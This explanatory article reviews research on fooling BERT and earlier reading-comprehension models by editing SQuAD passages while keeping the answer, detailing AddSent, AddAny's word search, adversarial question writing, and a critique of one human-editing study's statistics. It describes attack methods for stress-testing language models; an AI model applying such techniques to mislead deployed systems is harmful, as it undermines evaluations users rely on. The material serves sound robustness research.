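# Can people fool BERT by editing a passage while leaving the answer in it?

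## The reading task, BERT, and what it means to keep the answer intact

In machine reading comprehension, a program answers a question about a short text. In the extractive form, the answer is always a run of words copied from the text. Researchers use the task to measure how well programs handle language. From 2017 on, as the best programs approached human scores, some researchers began altering the texts to test how well the scores reflected that ability. In *Human Adversarial QA* (2020), Rahurkar, Olson and Tadepalli had fifteen people rewrite passages so that BERT, a language model from Google, would answer wrongly even though the correct answer was still there. The significance of such a result depends partly on how the test is scored and partly on what counts as leaving the answer in the passage.

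### SQuAD and its two scores

The passages in that experiment came from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by sampling 536 articles from the 10,000 highest-ranked in English Wikipedia, splitting them into paragraphs and dropping those under 500 characters, which left 23,215 passages. Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) then wrote up to five questions on each passage and highlighted the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 questions, each with an answer that is a span, an unbroken run of words in the passage. For example, one passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the gold answer, the one recorded as correct, is "gravity". The sentence that contains the gold answer is called the answer sentence.

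The instructions encouraged workers to write questions in their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the passage. The aim was to limit lexical overlap, the words a question shares with part of the passage, because a program can easily answer a question that repeats the sentence containing the answer almost word for word.

Two people who agree on an answer often highlight different words. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore collected at least two more answers from other workers for each question held back for testing. Most of the mismatches they found involved unimportant words, such as when one person marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". SQuAD has two scores, one of which penalizes such differences less than the other.

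Both begin with the same light clean-up. The official scoring script, in the copy that Hugging Face hosts, puts the text in lower case and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and surplus spaces. Exact match is then 1 if the predicted text equals a gold answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that the prediction contains, and

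F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the program predicts "monsoon trough" and the only gold answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". The clean-up removes "the" from the gold answer, leaving four words. The texts differ, so exact match is 0. Both predicted words occur in the gold answer, so precision is 2/2 = 1. They cover two of its four words, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. Token F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If a second worker had marked "monsoon trough", exact match and F1 would both be 1, because the script keeps the best result over all the gold answers.

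This matters when counting the errors that follow an edit to a passage, because exact match falls from 1 to 0 even if the edit only shifts the program's answer from the longer phrase to the shorter one. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, had this problem when models returned "from 26 metres" where the gold answer was "26 metres". They relaxed the rule to accept any short prediction that contained the gold answer.

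Exact match and F1 are much less reliable for newer language models, which compose an answer instead of copying a span. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scores with human judgements of 1,288 answers from eight such models, using four reading datasets other than SQuAD. The correlation averaged 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. BERT can only copy, so its scores are less affected, but the boundary problem remains.

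### How BERT picks an answer

BERT is a Transformer, a type of neural network. It turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens, to the left and to the right. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the network in two stages. In pre-training, they hid some of the tokens in about 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia and trained the network to recover them. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence had followed another in the original text. In fine-tuning, they continued the training on examples of a single task. For SQuAD, this took about half an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

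Fine-tuning for SQuAD adds very little to the network, just one vector S for starts and one vector E for ends. The question and the passage go in together as a single sequence. For each token i of the passage, BERT produces a final vector Tᵢ. The start score of the token is the dot product S·Tᵢ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products), and its end score is E·Tᵢ. A span that runs from token i to token j has the score

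S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, where j may not come before i,

and BERT returns the span with the highest sum. In training, a softmax function turns the start scores into probabilities: the probability that token i is the start is e to the power S·Tᵢ, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens of the passage. The end scores get the same treatment. The training then adjusts S, E and the whole network so as to raise the probabilities of the gold start and the gold end.

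The scores are relative, and this basic version always picks the highest-scoring span, however low its score, because every question in the original SQuAD has its answer in the passage. Each Tᵢ depends on the whole input, so an edit elsewhere in the passage, even in a different sentence, can change the gold answer's score.

An example with invented scores shows how an edit can work. The passage is "Anna Reid designed the Corran bridge. Tom Hale painted it in 1911." The question is "Who designed the Corran bridge?" An editor changes the first sentence to "Anna Reid drew up the plans for the Corran bridge." The answer is still "Anna Reid," but the sentence containing it no longer shares the word "designed" with the question. Suppose the scores of the gold span fall as follows, while those of "Tom Hale" stay the same.

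| Span (all scores invented) | Before: start + end | After: start + end |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Reid | 6.0 + 5.5 = 11.5 | 3.5 + 3.0 = 6.5 |
| Tom Hale | 3.8 + 3.4 = 7.2 | 3.8 + 3.4 = 7.2 |

Before the edit, BERT returns "Anna Reid" by a wide margin. Afterwards it returns "Tom Hale", although nothing about Tom Hale has changed and his score is no higher. The long span from "Anna" to "Hale" is also a candidate, but its sum after the edit is 3.5 + 3.4 = 6.9, which is lower than the score for "Tom Hale". In a real network all the scores would change at once, and some edits work mainly by raising the score of a wrong answer, such as by adding a sentence that resembles the question.

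### Three conditions for a successful edit

The bridge example counts as a success for the editor because three conditions all hold. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) express these conditions in symbols in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*. Here t is the passage, q is the question, f(t) is the edited passage, M is the model's answer and A is the right answer.

1. M(t, q) = A(t, q). The model was right before the edit.
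2. A(t, q) = A(f(t), q). The edit has not changed the right answer.
3. M(f(t), q) ≠ A(f(t), q). The model is wrong after the edit.

Levy and colleagues wrote these conditions to define when a particular shortcut misleads a model, but the conditions apply to any edit to a passage. An edit that meets the second condition is an answer-preserving edit, whether or not it fools a model or was intended to. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), the edits come from Wikipedia's revision histories, where people changed the text for ordinary reasons.

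The first condition excludes errors BERT already made on the unedited passages. The smaller of the two BERT models that Devlin and colleagues released had an exact match of 80.8% on SQuAD's development set, the portion used to test a system while it is being developed. If an experimenter skipped the first condition and drew questions at random from that set, nearly one in five would seem to show that BERT had been fooled before anyone edited the passage.

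None of the three conditions limits the size of the edit. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had earlier set a loose limit by requiring an altered test item to be "close" to the original. It also required the item to be valid, meaning that a human would judge the recorded answer to be correct for the altered item. Without the closeness requirement, an editor may rewrite the whole passage. That is a legitimate test, but when the model fails, it is harder to tell which change caused the failure.

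### A surviving string is not a surviving answer

A computer can check the first and third conditions by comparing strings, within the limits of exact match. For the second condition it is tempting to do the same and search the edited passage for the gold answer. That is not enough, as an example adapted from Schlegel and colleagues makes clear:

"Naomi Daniel curled in a goal from 26 metres. Then Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres."

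The question is who scored the farthest goal, and the gold answer is "Naomi Daniel". Suppose someone adds one word to the passage, so that the first sentence begins "Naomi Daniel almost curled in a goal". A string search would still find her name, but she no longer scored, and the right answer is now Amanda Collins. Scoring against the original gold answer would count a model as fooled if it noticed the change and answered "Amanda Collins", and would give full credit to a model that missed it.

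Jia and Liang contrast text with images. In computer vision, an attacker can add noise too faint to see and be confident that the picture still shows the same thing. But changing a single word in a paragraph can drastically alter its meaning, and they note that most edits to a sentence change what it means.

Schlegel and colleagues concluded that altering existing datasets automatically was not feasible, because someone would still have to check by hand how each change affected the meaning. Instead, they generated artificial football reports from templates, so that they knew the right answer both with and without words such as "almost". For each report they also made a control version with the altered sentence removed. Among the reports where the smaller BERT model, fine-tuned on SQuAD, was right on both the original and the control, it was right on only 13% of the altered versions. Across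 all the models they tested, 82% of such errors gave the answer to the original report. Human readers found the new answer in 87% of a sample of 100 altered reports.

So a slip of the "almost" kind would seldom produce a false success against BERT, which tends to stay with the old name, but other slips would. Suppose the first sentence about the bridge names Anna Reid and the second says that she designed it. If an editor cuts the first sentence and mentions Anna Reid somewhere else, in another connection, her name is still in the passage, but the passage no longer says that she designed the bridge. Almost any span that BERT then returns will count as a success for the editor, though no reader could have found the answer either.

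The second condition therefore needs a human judge. Levy and colleagues used a program to confirm that their rewording steps kept the answer's wording, but after reading the edited items themselves, they threw out 53 of the 300 made from SQuAD. In the 2020 experiment, participants were instructed to keep the correct answer in the paragraph, and a human expert then examined what they had written.

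### What high scores left open

BERT did very well by SQuAD's own measures. The best system that Devlin and colleagues entered, which combined several BERT models and used some extra training data, reached an exact match of 87.4% and an F1 of 93.2% on the test set, against human scores of 82.3% and 91.2%. The human scores are probably too low. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that they come from a single person's answers, and a person loses marks for highlighting a slightly different phrase. Even so, a program that matches people on the test set's 9,533 questions about Wikipedia might well seem to understand the articles.

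In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested a simple statistical model on the first version of SQuAD. Its features included the words shared by the question and each sentence, the length of the candidate answer and its grammatical type. The model picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time, even though the question writers had been told to use their own words, but it found the exact answer span only 40.4% of the time. A cruder baseline that relied on word overlap alone scored about 13% on that measure. Matching words was clearly not enough for a high score, but it gave a program much of what it needed to find the right sentence.

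A year later, *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) described a simple heuristic, which is to look for a phrase of the type the question asks for, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when", in a context that matches the question. FastQA, a fairly plain neural network designed around this heuristic, was competitive with much more elaborate systems of the time.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang attributed part of the problem to the guarantee that every passage contains an answer, which lets a system choose the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. They had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer, each with a plausible but wrong candidate in the text, and added them to the dataset to create SQuAD 2.0. A strong system that scored 85.8% F1 on the old test scored 66.3% on the new one, where people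 scored 89.5%. About half of the system's wrong answers to the unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible candidates.

BERT closed much of that gap within months. For SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues let it return no answer when no span beat a "no answer" score by a set margin, and it reached 83.1% F1. This improvement counts against the crudest version of the word-matching explanation, but a score on unedited passages cannot show whether a system follows what the text says or looks for a name near the question's own words. Both kinds of system will answer "Anna Reid" when the passage reads "Anna Reid designed the Corran bridge". Their answers differ when somebody rewrites the sentence without the question's words but keeps Anna Reid as the designer.

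## 2017 to early 2020: added sentences and questions written to defeat a model

Jia and Liang considered that kind of rewording in 2017 but decided against it because no program could paraphrase reliably enough to keep the meaning. Instead, they added a new sentence to the end of the passage and left the rest unchanged. The gold answer remains correct as long as the new sentence does not contradict it. They preferred the end because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and a new sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

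They added a distractor sentence, which resembles the question but does not answer it, and expected the systems of the time to confuse it with the real answer sentence. They called this weakness overstability, meaning that a system treats two sentences with different meanings the same way. An image classifier that fails because of invisible noise has the opposite fault, since it reacts to a difference that does not matter.

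### Building a distractor sentence

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and swaps names and numbers for their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, the program leaves the passage as it was.
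2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the gold answer. Jia and Liang had prepared one fake answer for each of 26 types. Here it is "Central Park", and for a person it is "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the grammar of the statement. Three others then remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the gold answer.

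AddSent tries each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds one of them at random, so it needs no access to the model.

People had only a small part in writing the added sentences. Crowdworkers repaired sentences that a program had generated, and they never saw how the model answered. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one system and found only 7 in which a crowdworker had made a substantive change beyond the repair.

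AddAny dispenses with grammar and with people. It adds ten words, drawn at first at random from a list of common English words, and then improves them one position at a time. For each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and it keeps whichever gives the lowest expected F1:

expected F1 = sum over all possible answers a of P(a) × F1(a, gold answer),

where P(a) is the probability that the model assigns to answer a. Suppose a model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.7 and a completely wrong answer 0.3. The expected F1 is 0.7. If a new word shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected F1 falls to 0.6. The model's top answer is still right, but the search now knows that the word helped. It stops once the top answer has no word in common with the gold answer. This can take thousands of queries, and it works only on a model that reveals its probabilities.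 The result is gibberish full of words from the question.

### Sixteen systems and a fixed recipe

Jia and Liang ran AddSent on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, a much larger drop than for human readers. AddOneSent, which uses no information about the system it attacks, still lowered the average to about 47%.

They tried AddAny on four of the systems, two versions each of the neural networks BiDAF and Match-LSTM. The four systems' average F1 was 75.7% on the original passages, 31.3% under AddSent and 6.7% under AddAny. When the AddAny search was limited to common words, with none taken specially from the question, the average was 46.1%. The question's own words therefore caused much of the drop, but common words in a meaningless order were enough to cause many errors.

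Jia and Liang checked 100 of the failures by hand and found only one added sentence that a reader could take as an answer to the question, so faulty test items do not explain the drop. (In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".) In 96.6% of the four systems' failures under AddSent, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. Four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original passage for 41.5% of the questions that the stronger BiDAF system still answered correctly, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong only after the sentence was added, which is a sign of word matching.

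A system can learn the pattern of AddSent's distractor sentences, which weakens AddSent as a test. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with uncorrected distractor sentences, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they changed the list of fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage, the retrained system scored only 39.2%. Apparently it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject fake answers such as Jeff Dean.

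None of these sixteen systems was BERT, which came out a year later. The experiment left the answer sentence intact, so it could show only that other text in the passage led the systems to wrong answers. It did not test whether they would have recognised the answer sentence in different words.

### Quiz writers who could see the model's guesses

A person who can see when a model fails can try different ways to fool it. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited people who write questions for Quizbowl, an American academic quiz competition. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that runs from obscure to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Automatic methods did badly on texts this long; a paraphrasing network gave valid results for only 3% of the questions.

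There is no passage in this task. The question is the whole input, and the program has to name a well-known person, place, work or other entity from what it learned in advance. As an author typed, the screen showed the program's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced them. One program was a conventional retrieval system, and for this the highlights marked the words that matched its index. The other was a neural network, for which the importance of word i was

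∂f/∂vᵢ · vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the vector for the word and f is the model's output for its prediction. The derivative measures how fast the output changes as the vector changes. Multiplying it by the vector gives an estimate of how much the output would fall if the word were not there.

Wallace and colleagues describe how a writer might develop a question about Brahms. The first draft names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the pieces on which Brahms based one of his works, and the program answers correctly almost at once. The writer notices that Pohl's name is in the Wikipedia article on Brahms and replaces it with his job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein. The program now answers Chopin. The next sentence mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the program answers correctly again. The writer then gives the title in German instead, and the program returns to a wrong answer.

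The 115 authors produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural network. Human players found a sample of them no harder than ordinary questions. A third program, which no author had written against, answered 54.1% of regular questions correctly but only 32.4% of those from the first round, which targeted the retrieval system. Questions aimed at the neural network, however, barely lowered the retrieval system's accuracy.

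The study doesn't report how often question writers succeeded, since they could give up and submit a question that the program could answer. Wording was also not the only source of difficulty. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% paraphrased familiar clues, 25% required several steps of reasoning, and 26% used facts that were new to the program, with some questions in more than one category. A program that fails on questions with new facts may lack the information it needs. In reading comprehension the passage supplies the facts, so missing information is less often a possible explanation for failure.

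### 36,000 questions about unchanged passages

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write questions about SQuAD passages that would defeat a live model. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the same question, and the worker could keep trying until the model failed.

The scoring was lenient, and the model won if the token F1 between its answer and the worker's was above 40%. If the model had answered "monsoon trough" and the worker "movement of the monsoon trough", the model would have won, although exact match would count its answer as an error.

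Bartolo and colleagues repeated the exercise with three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF and the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa (a network of BERT's design with an improved training procedure). They collected 12,000 questions written to defeat each one.

| Model | Exact match on SQuAD's own questions | How often workers beat it | Average longest run of words shared by question and passage |
|---|---|---|---|
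| BiDAF | 65.5% | 59.4% | 2.2 words |
| BERT | 82.7% | 47.1% | 2.1 words |
| RoBERTa | 86.9% | 44.0% | 2.0 words |

In SQuAD itself, the average shared run is 3.0 words. BERT scored 17 points higher than BiDAF on SQuAD's questions, yet workers still beat it nearly half the time.

Of the 1,386 workers who took a training task, which included a round against BiDAF, 752 qualified. They were advised on screen to avoid words from the paragraph, and they evidently did. Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each dataset. The passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF.

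Some of the questions that beat BERT did not expose a lasting weakness. Bartolo and colleagues removed questions that were too unclear or too hard for other readers from the sets they used for testing. They also retrained BERT on the same data, changing only its random starting values and the order of the examples. The original copy had an exact match score of zero on the questions that beat it, because only questions it got wrong were selected. The retrained copies averaged 19.7% on the validation set, so about a fifth of the defeats depended on chance in how the original copy was trained.

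Training on questions written to defeat a model partly fixed the remaining failures. When Bartolo and colleagues added 10,000 questions written against BERT to SQuAD's training data, BERT's F1 rose from 35.9% to 54.1% on new questions written against BERT and from 28.9% to 45.7% on those written against RoBERTa. Its performance on SQuAD did not fall. The gain was broader than BiDAF's from training on AddSent's distractor sentences, but BERT still missed a large share of the questions.

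### The experiment nobody had run

A new question can create the same mismatch of words as an edited passage. Given the passage "Anna Reid designed the Corran bridge", a worker could ask who drew up the plans for the bridge. But the model has not answered this question before, so if it fails, the cause may be the wording or the question may be harder. Many of the questions in *Beat the AI* were harder, and some called for outside knowledge or several steps of inference. When the model has already answered a question correctly and the question stays fixed, only the passage has changed. The 47.1% for BERT is therefore not directly comparable with a success rate for passage edits.

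Other researchers had asked people to rewrite existing texts, but usually to change the right answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, with as few changes as possible. They also used a task in which a program must decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Workers rewrote the first sentence and left the second alone to change the correct verdict, which is close to editing a passage under a fixed question. BERT's accuracy dropped by more than 30 points on the rewritten pairs, but the workers had no live model to fool.

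Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) came even closer to testing this question in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small changes to test items from ten datasets, several of them for reading comprehension. In one passage about a secret agent, a few added words change which man is armed with spy gadgets, while the question stays the same. In passages about wars, the experts sometimes changed the order in which the text mentions two events. This doesn't necessarily change which event happened first, so a few of the edits may well have preserved the answer.

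Gardner and colleagues deliberately edited without using a model. They argued that an editor who watches one model's answers will gradually tailor the edits to that model's quirks. Results from the retrained copies of BERT partly support this concern. They described adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct answer, as almost the opposite of their method.

| Study | What people wrote or edited | Did they see a live model's answers? | The right answer |
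|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | Repairs to an added sentence | No | Had to stay the same |
| Wallace and colleagues | A whole quiz question | Yes | Chosen by the writer |
| Bartolo and colleagues | A question about a fixed passage | Yes | Chosen by the writer |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Reviews and sentence pairs | No | Had to change |
| Gardner and colleagues | Passages, questions and other inputs | No | Usually changed |
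| Rahurkar and colleagues | The passage, under a fixed question | Yes | Had to stay the same |

Rahurkar and colleagues claim more than this in their abstract, where they write that published work had altered questions "without changing the background context". That is true of some of the studies they cite, but their related-work section describes AddSent and AddAny, which both add text to the passage. In that section they say the major difference is their classification of the attacks that users devised in a limited time. They credit the idea for their interface to Nie and colleagues, who had people try to fool a live model that judged pairs of sentences. They cite neither *Trick Me If You Can* nor *Beat the AI*.

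In earlier studies, people had added sentences to passages, written new questions to defeat live models, and edited passages without seeing a model's answers. The remaining, narrower claim to novelty is that none of these studies had people freely rewrite a reading-comprehension passage while watching a model's answers, with the question fixed and the gold answer still correct.

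## Late 2020: fifteen people edit ten passages

Rahurkar and colleagues presented their experiment in 2020 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Their fifteen participants all had some background in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that BERT belongs to, from a graduate course or research. Before starting, they heard a short introduction to BERT and question answering.

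The researchers picked ten SQuAD topics at random, then one passage at random from each. Each passage came with one question, which BERT answered correctly on the unedited text. Rahurkar and colleagues do not explain how they chose among SQuAD's several questions for each passage, or how many they passed over because BERT got them wrong.

Each of the fifteen participants edited all ten passages in a forty-minute session, with four minutes for each passage. The sessions totaled ten hours. Participants could change single words or whole sentences, and anyone who finished a passage early could use the remaining time on an earlier one.

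### Four minutes at the interface

The paper's main example is the question "How are chloroplasts similar to mitochondria?" Chloroplasts are the parts of a plant cell that carry out photosynthesis. The passage has four sentences. The third begins "Chloroplasts, like mitochondria, contain their own DNA", and the gold answer is "contain their own DNA".

Here is how one participant's four minutes might go. The sequence is invented, but Rahurkar and colleagues report that the first successful edit in it did fool BERT.

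The screen shows the passage, the question and the correct answer, with a text box below for the edited passage. The participant reads for a minute, deletes the last sentence, about cell division, and clicks "Predict". BERT still returns "contain their own DNA", so the attempt fails.

She then splits the answer sentence into two sentences and moves them apart. She clicks Predict again, and BERT gives a wrong answer. She clicks Submit to record the success. With a minute left, she moves one of the two sentences elsewhere in the passage and tries again. BERT is still wrong, and she submits this version too.

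She has made three attempts. Two succeeded, but both used the same idea. The rules allowed this, since participants could use Predict as often as they liked and submit several edited passages. Rahurkar and colleagues removed duplicates from the successful submissions, so submitting identical text twice would have added only one success. They don't mention treating slightly different versions as duplicates or removing repeated failures. If repeated failures stayed in the total, the success rates are a little too low.

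### Which passages, and which BERT

Rahurkar and colleagues write that their passages came from SQuAD's test set, but the passages probably came from the development set, because the SQuAD project does not release its test set. A team that wants an official score has to submit its model, and the project runs it on the hidden questions. The test set was already hidden and the development set public in 2017, according to *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017).

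The chloroplast question is in the public set. The *Chloroplast* page on SQuAD's website has the passage, the question and the answers of three crowdworkers, who all marked "contain their own DNA". Other examples in the paper also fit titles of the 48 articles on SQuAD's public development list. One mentions non-conservative forces, which fits "Force", and another describes water flowing towards the Atlantic and the Pacific, which fits "Amazon rainforest".

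This mistake probably did not affect the results, because researchers do not normally train BERT on either set. It makes the experiment easier to repeat, since anyone can download the development set, but the paper does not identify all ten passages.

The article on chloroplasts is in the development set for SQuAD 1.1 but not in the list for SQuAD 2.0, so the passages seem to come from the original dataset. The researchers could still have fine-tuned the model on either version. According to the paper, special characters placed next to the gold answer could make the model return nothing. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can do that because the dataset includes unanswerable questions, but a software quirk could have the same effect.

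An edit can succeed by making BERT pick the wrong name or return nothing, since both count as failures to match the gold answer. In the first case, BERT has confused one part of the passage with another. In the second, it may still have scored the gold answer above every other span, but not above "no answer".

Rahurkar and colleagues also don't specify which BERT model they used. BERT models vary in size and in how people have fine-tuned them. On SQuAD 2.0's leaderboard, one entry called "BERT-base single model" has an exact match of 72.1%, while Google's own single BERT model has 80.0%. A success rate against an unspecified BERT is hard to reproduce or compare with rates from other experiments.

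Rahurkar later wrote a graduate thesis at Oregon State University, *Adversarial Attacks in Natural Language Question-Answering* (2021). Judging by its title, it may contain the missing details.

### Ten rates and an average that doesn't fit them

For each passage, Rahurkar and colleagues combined the attempts of all fifteen participants and reported the share that succeeded.

| Passage | Success rate |
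|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 10 | 43% |

They give the mean success rate as 36.2%, with a standard deviation of 13.32. (The standard deviation measures how far the individual figures typically lie from their mean.) But the ten rates in the table have a different mean:

The average of 10%, 51%, 23%, 41%, 37%, 32%, 57%, 17%, 64% and 43% is 37.5%.

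Rounding can't explain the difference. If the researchers rounded each rate to the nearest whole percent, each reported rate is off by at most half a point, so the true mean of the ten is between 37% and 38%.

The published standard deviation, 13.32, is further off. The squared distances of the ten rates from 37.5 add up to 2,724.5. Dividing by ten gives a variance of 272.45, whose square root is 16.5. Dividing by nine, as statisticians usually do for a sample from a larger group, gives a standard deviation of 17.4. The paper also reports a variance of 177.36, whose square root is 13.32, so the published standard deviation is not a simple misprint.

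The researchers most likely calculated one success rate for each participant and then averaged the fifteen rates. They describe their calculation as covering "all participants over all paragraph-question pairs", which fits this but is too vague to confirm it.

They may instead have pooled every attempt and divided the successes by the total. Pooling would give a lower mean than 37.5% if people made more attempts on the harder passages, which is plausible, since a failed attempt is a reason to try again. But pooling does not explain the standard deviation. If every attempt scores either 0 or 100, and 36.2% of them score 100, the standard deviation is

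100 × √(0.362 × 0.638) ≈ 48.

A third possibility is that they weighted the ten passages by the number of attempts on each. With the right numbers, this could produce both reported figures, but the paper does not say how many attempts each passage received.

### How many attempts were there?

Assuming ordinary rounding, the published success rate of 51% on passage 2 requires at least 35 attempts. Eighteen successes in 35 attempts is 51.4%, while 17 in 33 is 51.5%, which rounds to 52%. The fifteen participants therefore averaged more than two attempts each on this passage.

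The total number of attempts also has a rough upper limit. Rahurkar and colleagues counted the successful edits of each type, and their counts add up to 118. Some edits combined several types, so there were probably no more than 118 distinct successes. If these were 36.2% of all attempts, there were at most about 326 attempts, or a little over two per person per passage. If everyone tried every passage at least once, there were at least 150.

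The paper gives no confidence intervals, and with numbers this small they would be wide. For a rate p from n independent attempts, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error for 18 successes in 35 attempts is about 8.4 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 35% to 68%. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts were not independent. A participant who finds an edit that works can vary it slightly and will probably succeed again.

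Rahurkar and colleagues describe passages 1 and 8 as significantly harder to attack than others, but they report no statistical test. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 64% if there were even twenty attempts on each passage, but it could easily explain the gap between 37% and 43%.

The choice of passages also adds uncertainty, because another ten could have produced a noticeably different mean. If these ten are a random sample of the SQuAD passages and questions that BERT gets right, a standard 95% interval around their mean of 37.5% runs from about 25% to 50%.

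If 13.32 is the standard deviation of the participants' individual success rates, it is only weak evidence that some of them were better at this than others. The fifteen participants made between 150 and 326 attempts in total, or about 10 to 22 each. If every attempt had the same 36.2% chance of success, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points with 10 attempts each, and about 10 points with 22. The reported figure lies between the two.

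### Attempts, people and passages

Whichever way the researchers averaged, 36.2% is a success rate per attempt, so we can't tell from it how many of the ten passages a typical participant broke. Suppose someone makes three attempts on each passage and succeeds in 11 of the 30, a rate of 36.7%. That person could have broken all ten passages, or only four, with three successes on each of three passages and two on the fourth.

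If people keep trying, the chance of breaking a passage is higher than the chance that one attempt will work. With a 36.2% chance each time and independent attempts, the probability of at least one success in three attempts is

1 − 0.638³ ≈ 0.74.

In practice it would vary a great deal by passage. On passage 1, the same calculation with a 10% chance gives only 27%.

Rahurkar and colleagues write that most participants successfully attacked passages 7 and 9. They may have counted this separately, but it does not follow from the published success rates. The 57% for passage 7 could be 28 successes in 49 attempts, with all 28 coming from just seven of the fifteen participants.

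All ten rates in the table are above zero, so at least one participant fooled BERT on each passage. If the passages are a random sample, this is fairly strong evidence that few such passages can withstand fifteen people with four minutes each. If 26% of passages could, the chance of drawing ten that could not would be 0.74 to the tenth power, or about 5%, so a share much above 26% is hard to reconcile with the result. This assumes that the successes on the hardest passages were real, and there may have been only a few on passage 1.

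The experiment started only with questions that BERT got right, and the participants were actively looking for failures. They could watch BERT's answer, drop an edit that did not work and build on one that did. Somebody revising an encyclopaedia article has neither that aim nor that feedback, so the 36.2% error rate is not an estimate of how often BERT fails on ordinary text. It also cannot be used to measure how much editing raises BERT's error rate by comparing it with the original SQuAD test set, where Google's single BERT model had an exact match of 85.1% and so missed on 14.9% of the questions.

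### When a shorter answer counts as a failure

An attempt succeeded when BERT's answer did not match the gold answer. Rahurkar and colleagues do not explain how closely the two had to match. If they compared BERT's answer with only one of the crowdworkers' answers, their test was stricter than SQuAD's scoring script, which accepts any of them.

The crowdworkers disagreed about another SQuAD question on the chloroplast passage, "What influences chloroplasts' behavior?" Two marked "environmental factors like light color and intensity", and one marked just "environmental factors".

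Suppose someone edits the passage and BERT returns "light color and intensity". Most teachers would accept that answer, but it matches neither of the marked phrases, so exact match is 0. All four of BERT's words are in the longer phrase, which has seven words, so precision is 1, recall is 4/7, and token F1 is about 0.73. The editor would have fooled BERT by a strict match, but not by the rule that Bartolo and colleagues used, where the model wins if F1 is above 40%.

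If BERT returned "environmental factors", as one crowdworker did, an interface that accepts only the longer phrase would record another success for the editor.

Such near misses are common on unedited passages. The same Google model that had an exact match of 85.1% had an F1 of 91.8%. Answers that match exactly have an F1 of 1, so they contribute 85.1 points of the 91.8. The remaining 6.7 points come from the 14.9% of answers that did not match exactly. Those answers therefore had an average F1 of about

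6.7 / 14.9 ≈ 0.45.

An answer marked wrong under exact match often shares much of its wording with a gold answer. These near misses may make up a smaller share of wrong answers after a deliberate edit, particularly one that leads BERT to a different sentence. Checking this would require BERT's answer for every successful attempt, and the paper gives only a few examples.

The participants may have filtered out some of these cases. They were supposed to click Submit only when BERT was wrong, and a person with a background in deep learning might not submit an answer that had merely lost a word. However, Rahurkar and colleagues also describe sorting all the collected attempts by whether the prediction matched the gold answer, so it is unclear how much the participants' judgement affected the rates. The human expert's check does not rule out such cases either, because an edited passage can keep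 its meaning and the gold answer even if BERT's supposedly wrong answer is acceptable.

### No comparison with harmless edits

The experiment has no control group. The ten unedited passages can't serve as one because the researchers chose questions that BERT already answered correctly, and BERT would normally give the same answers if run again on the same text.

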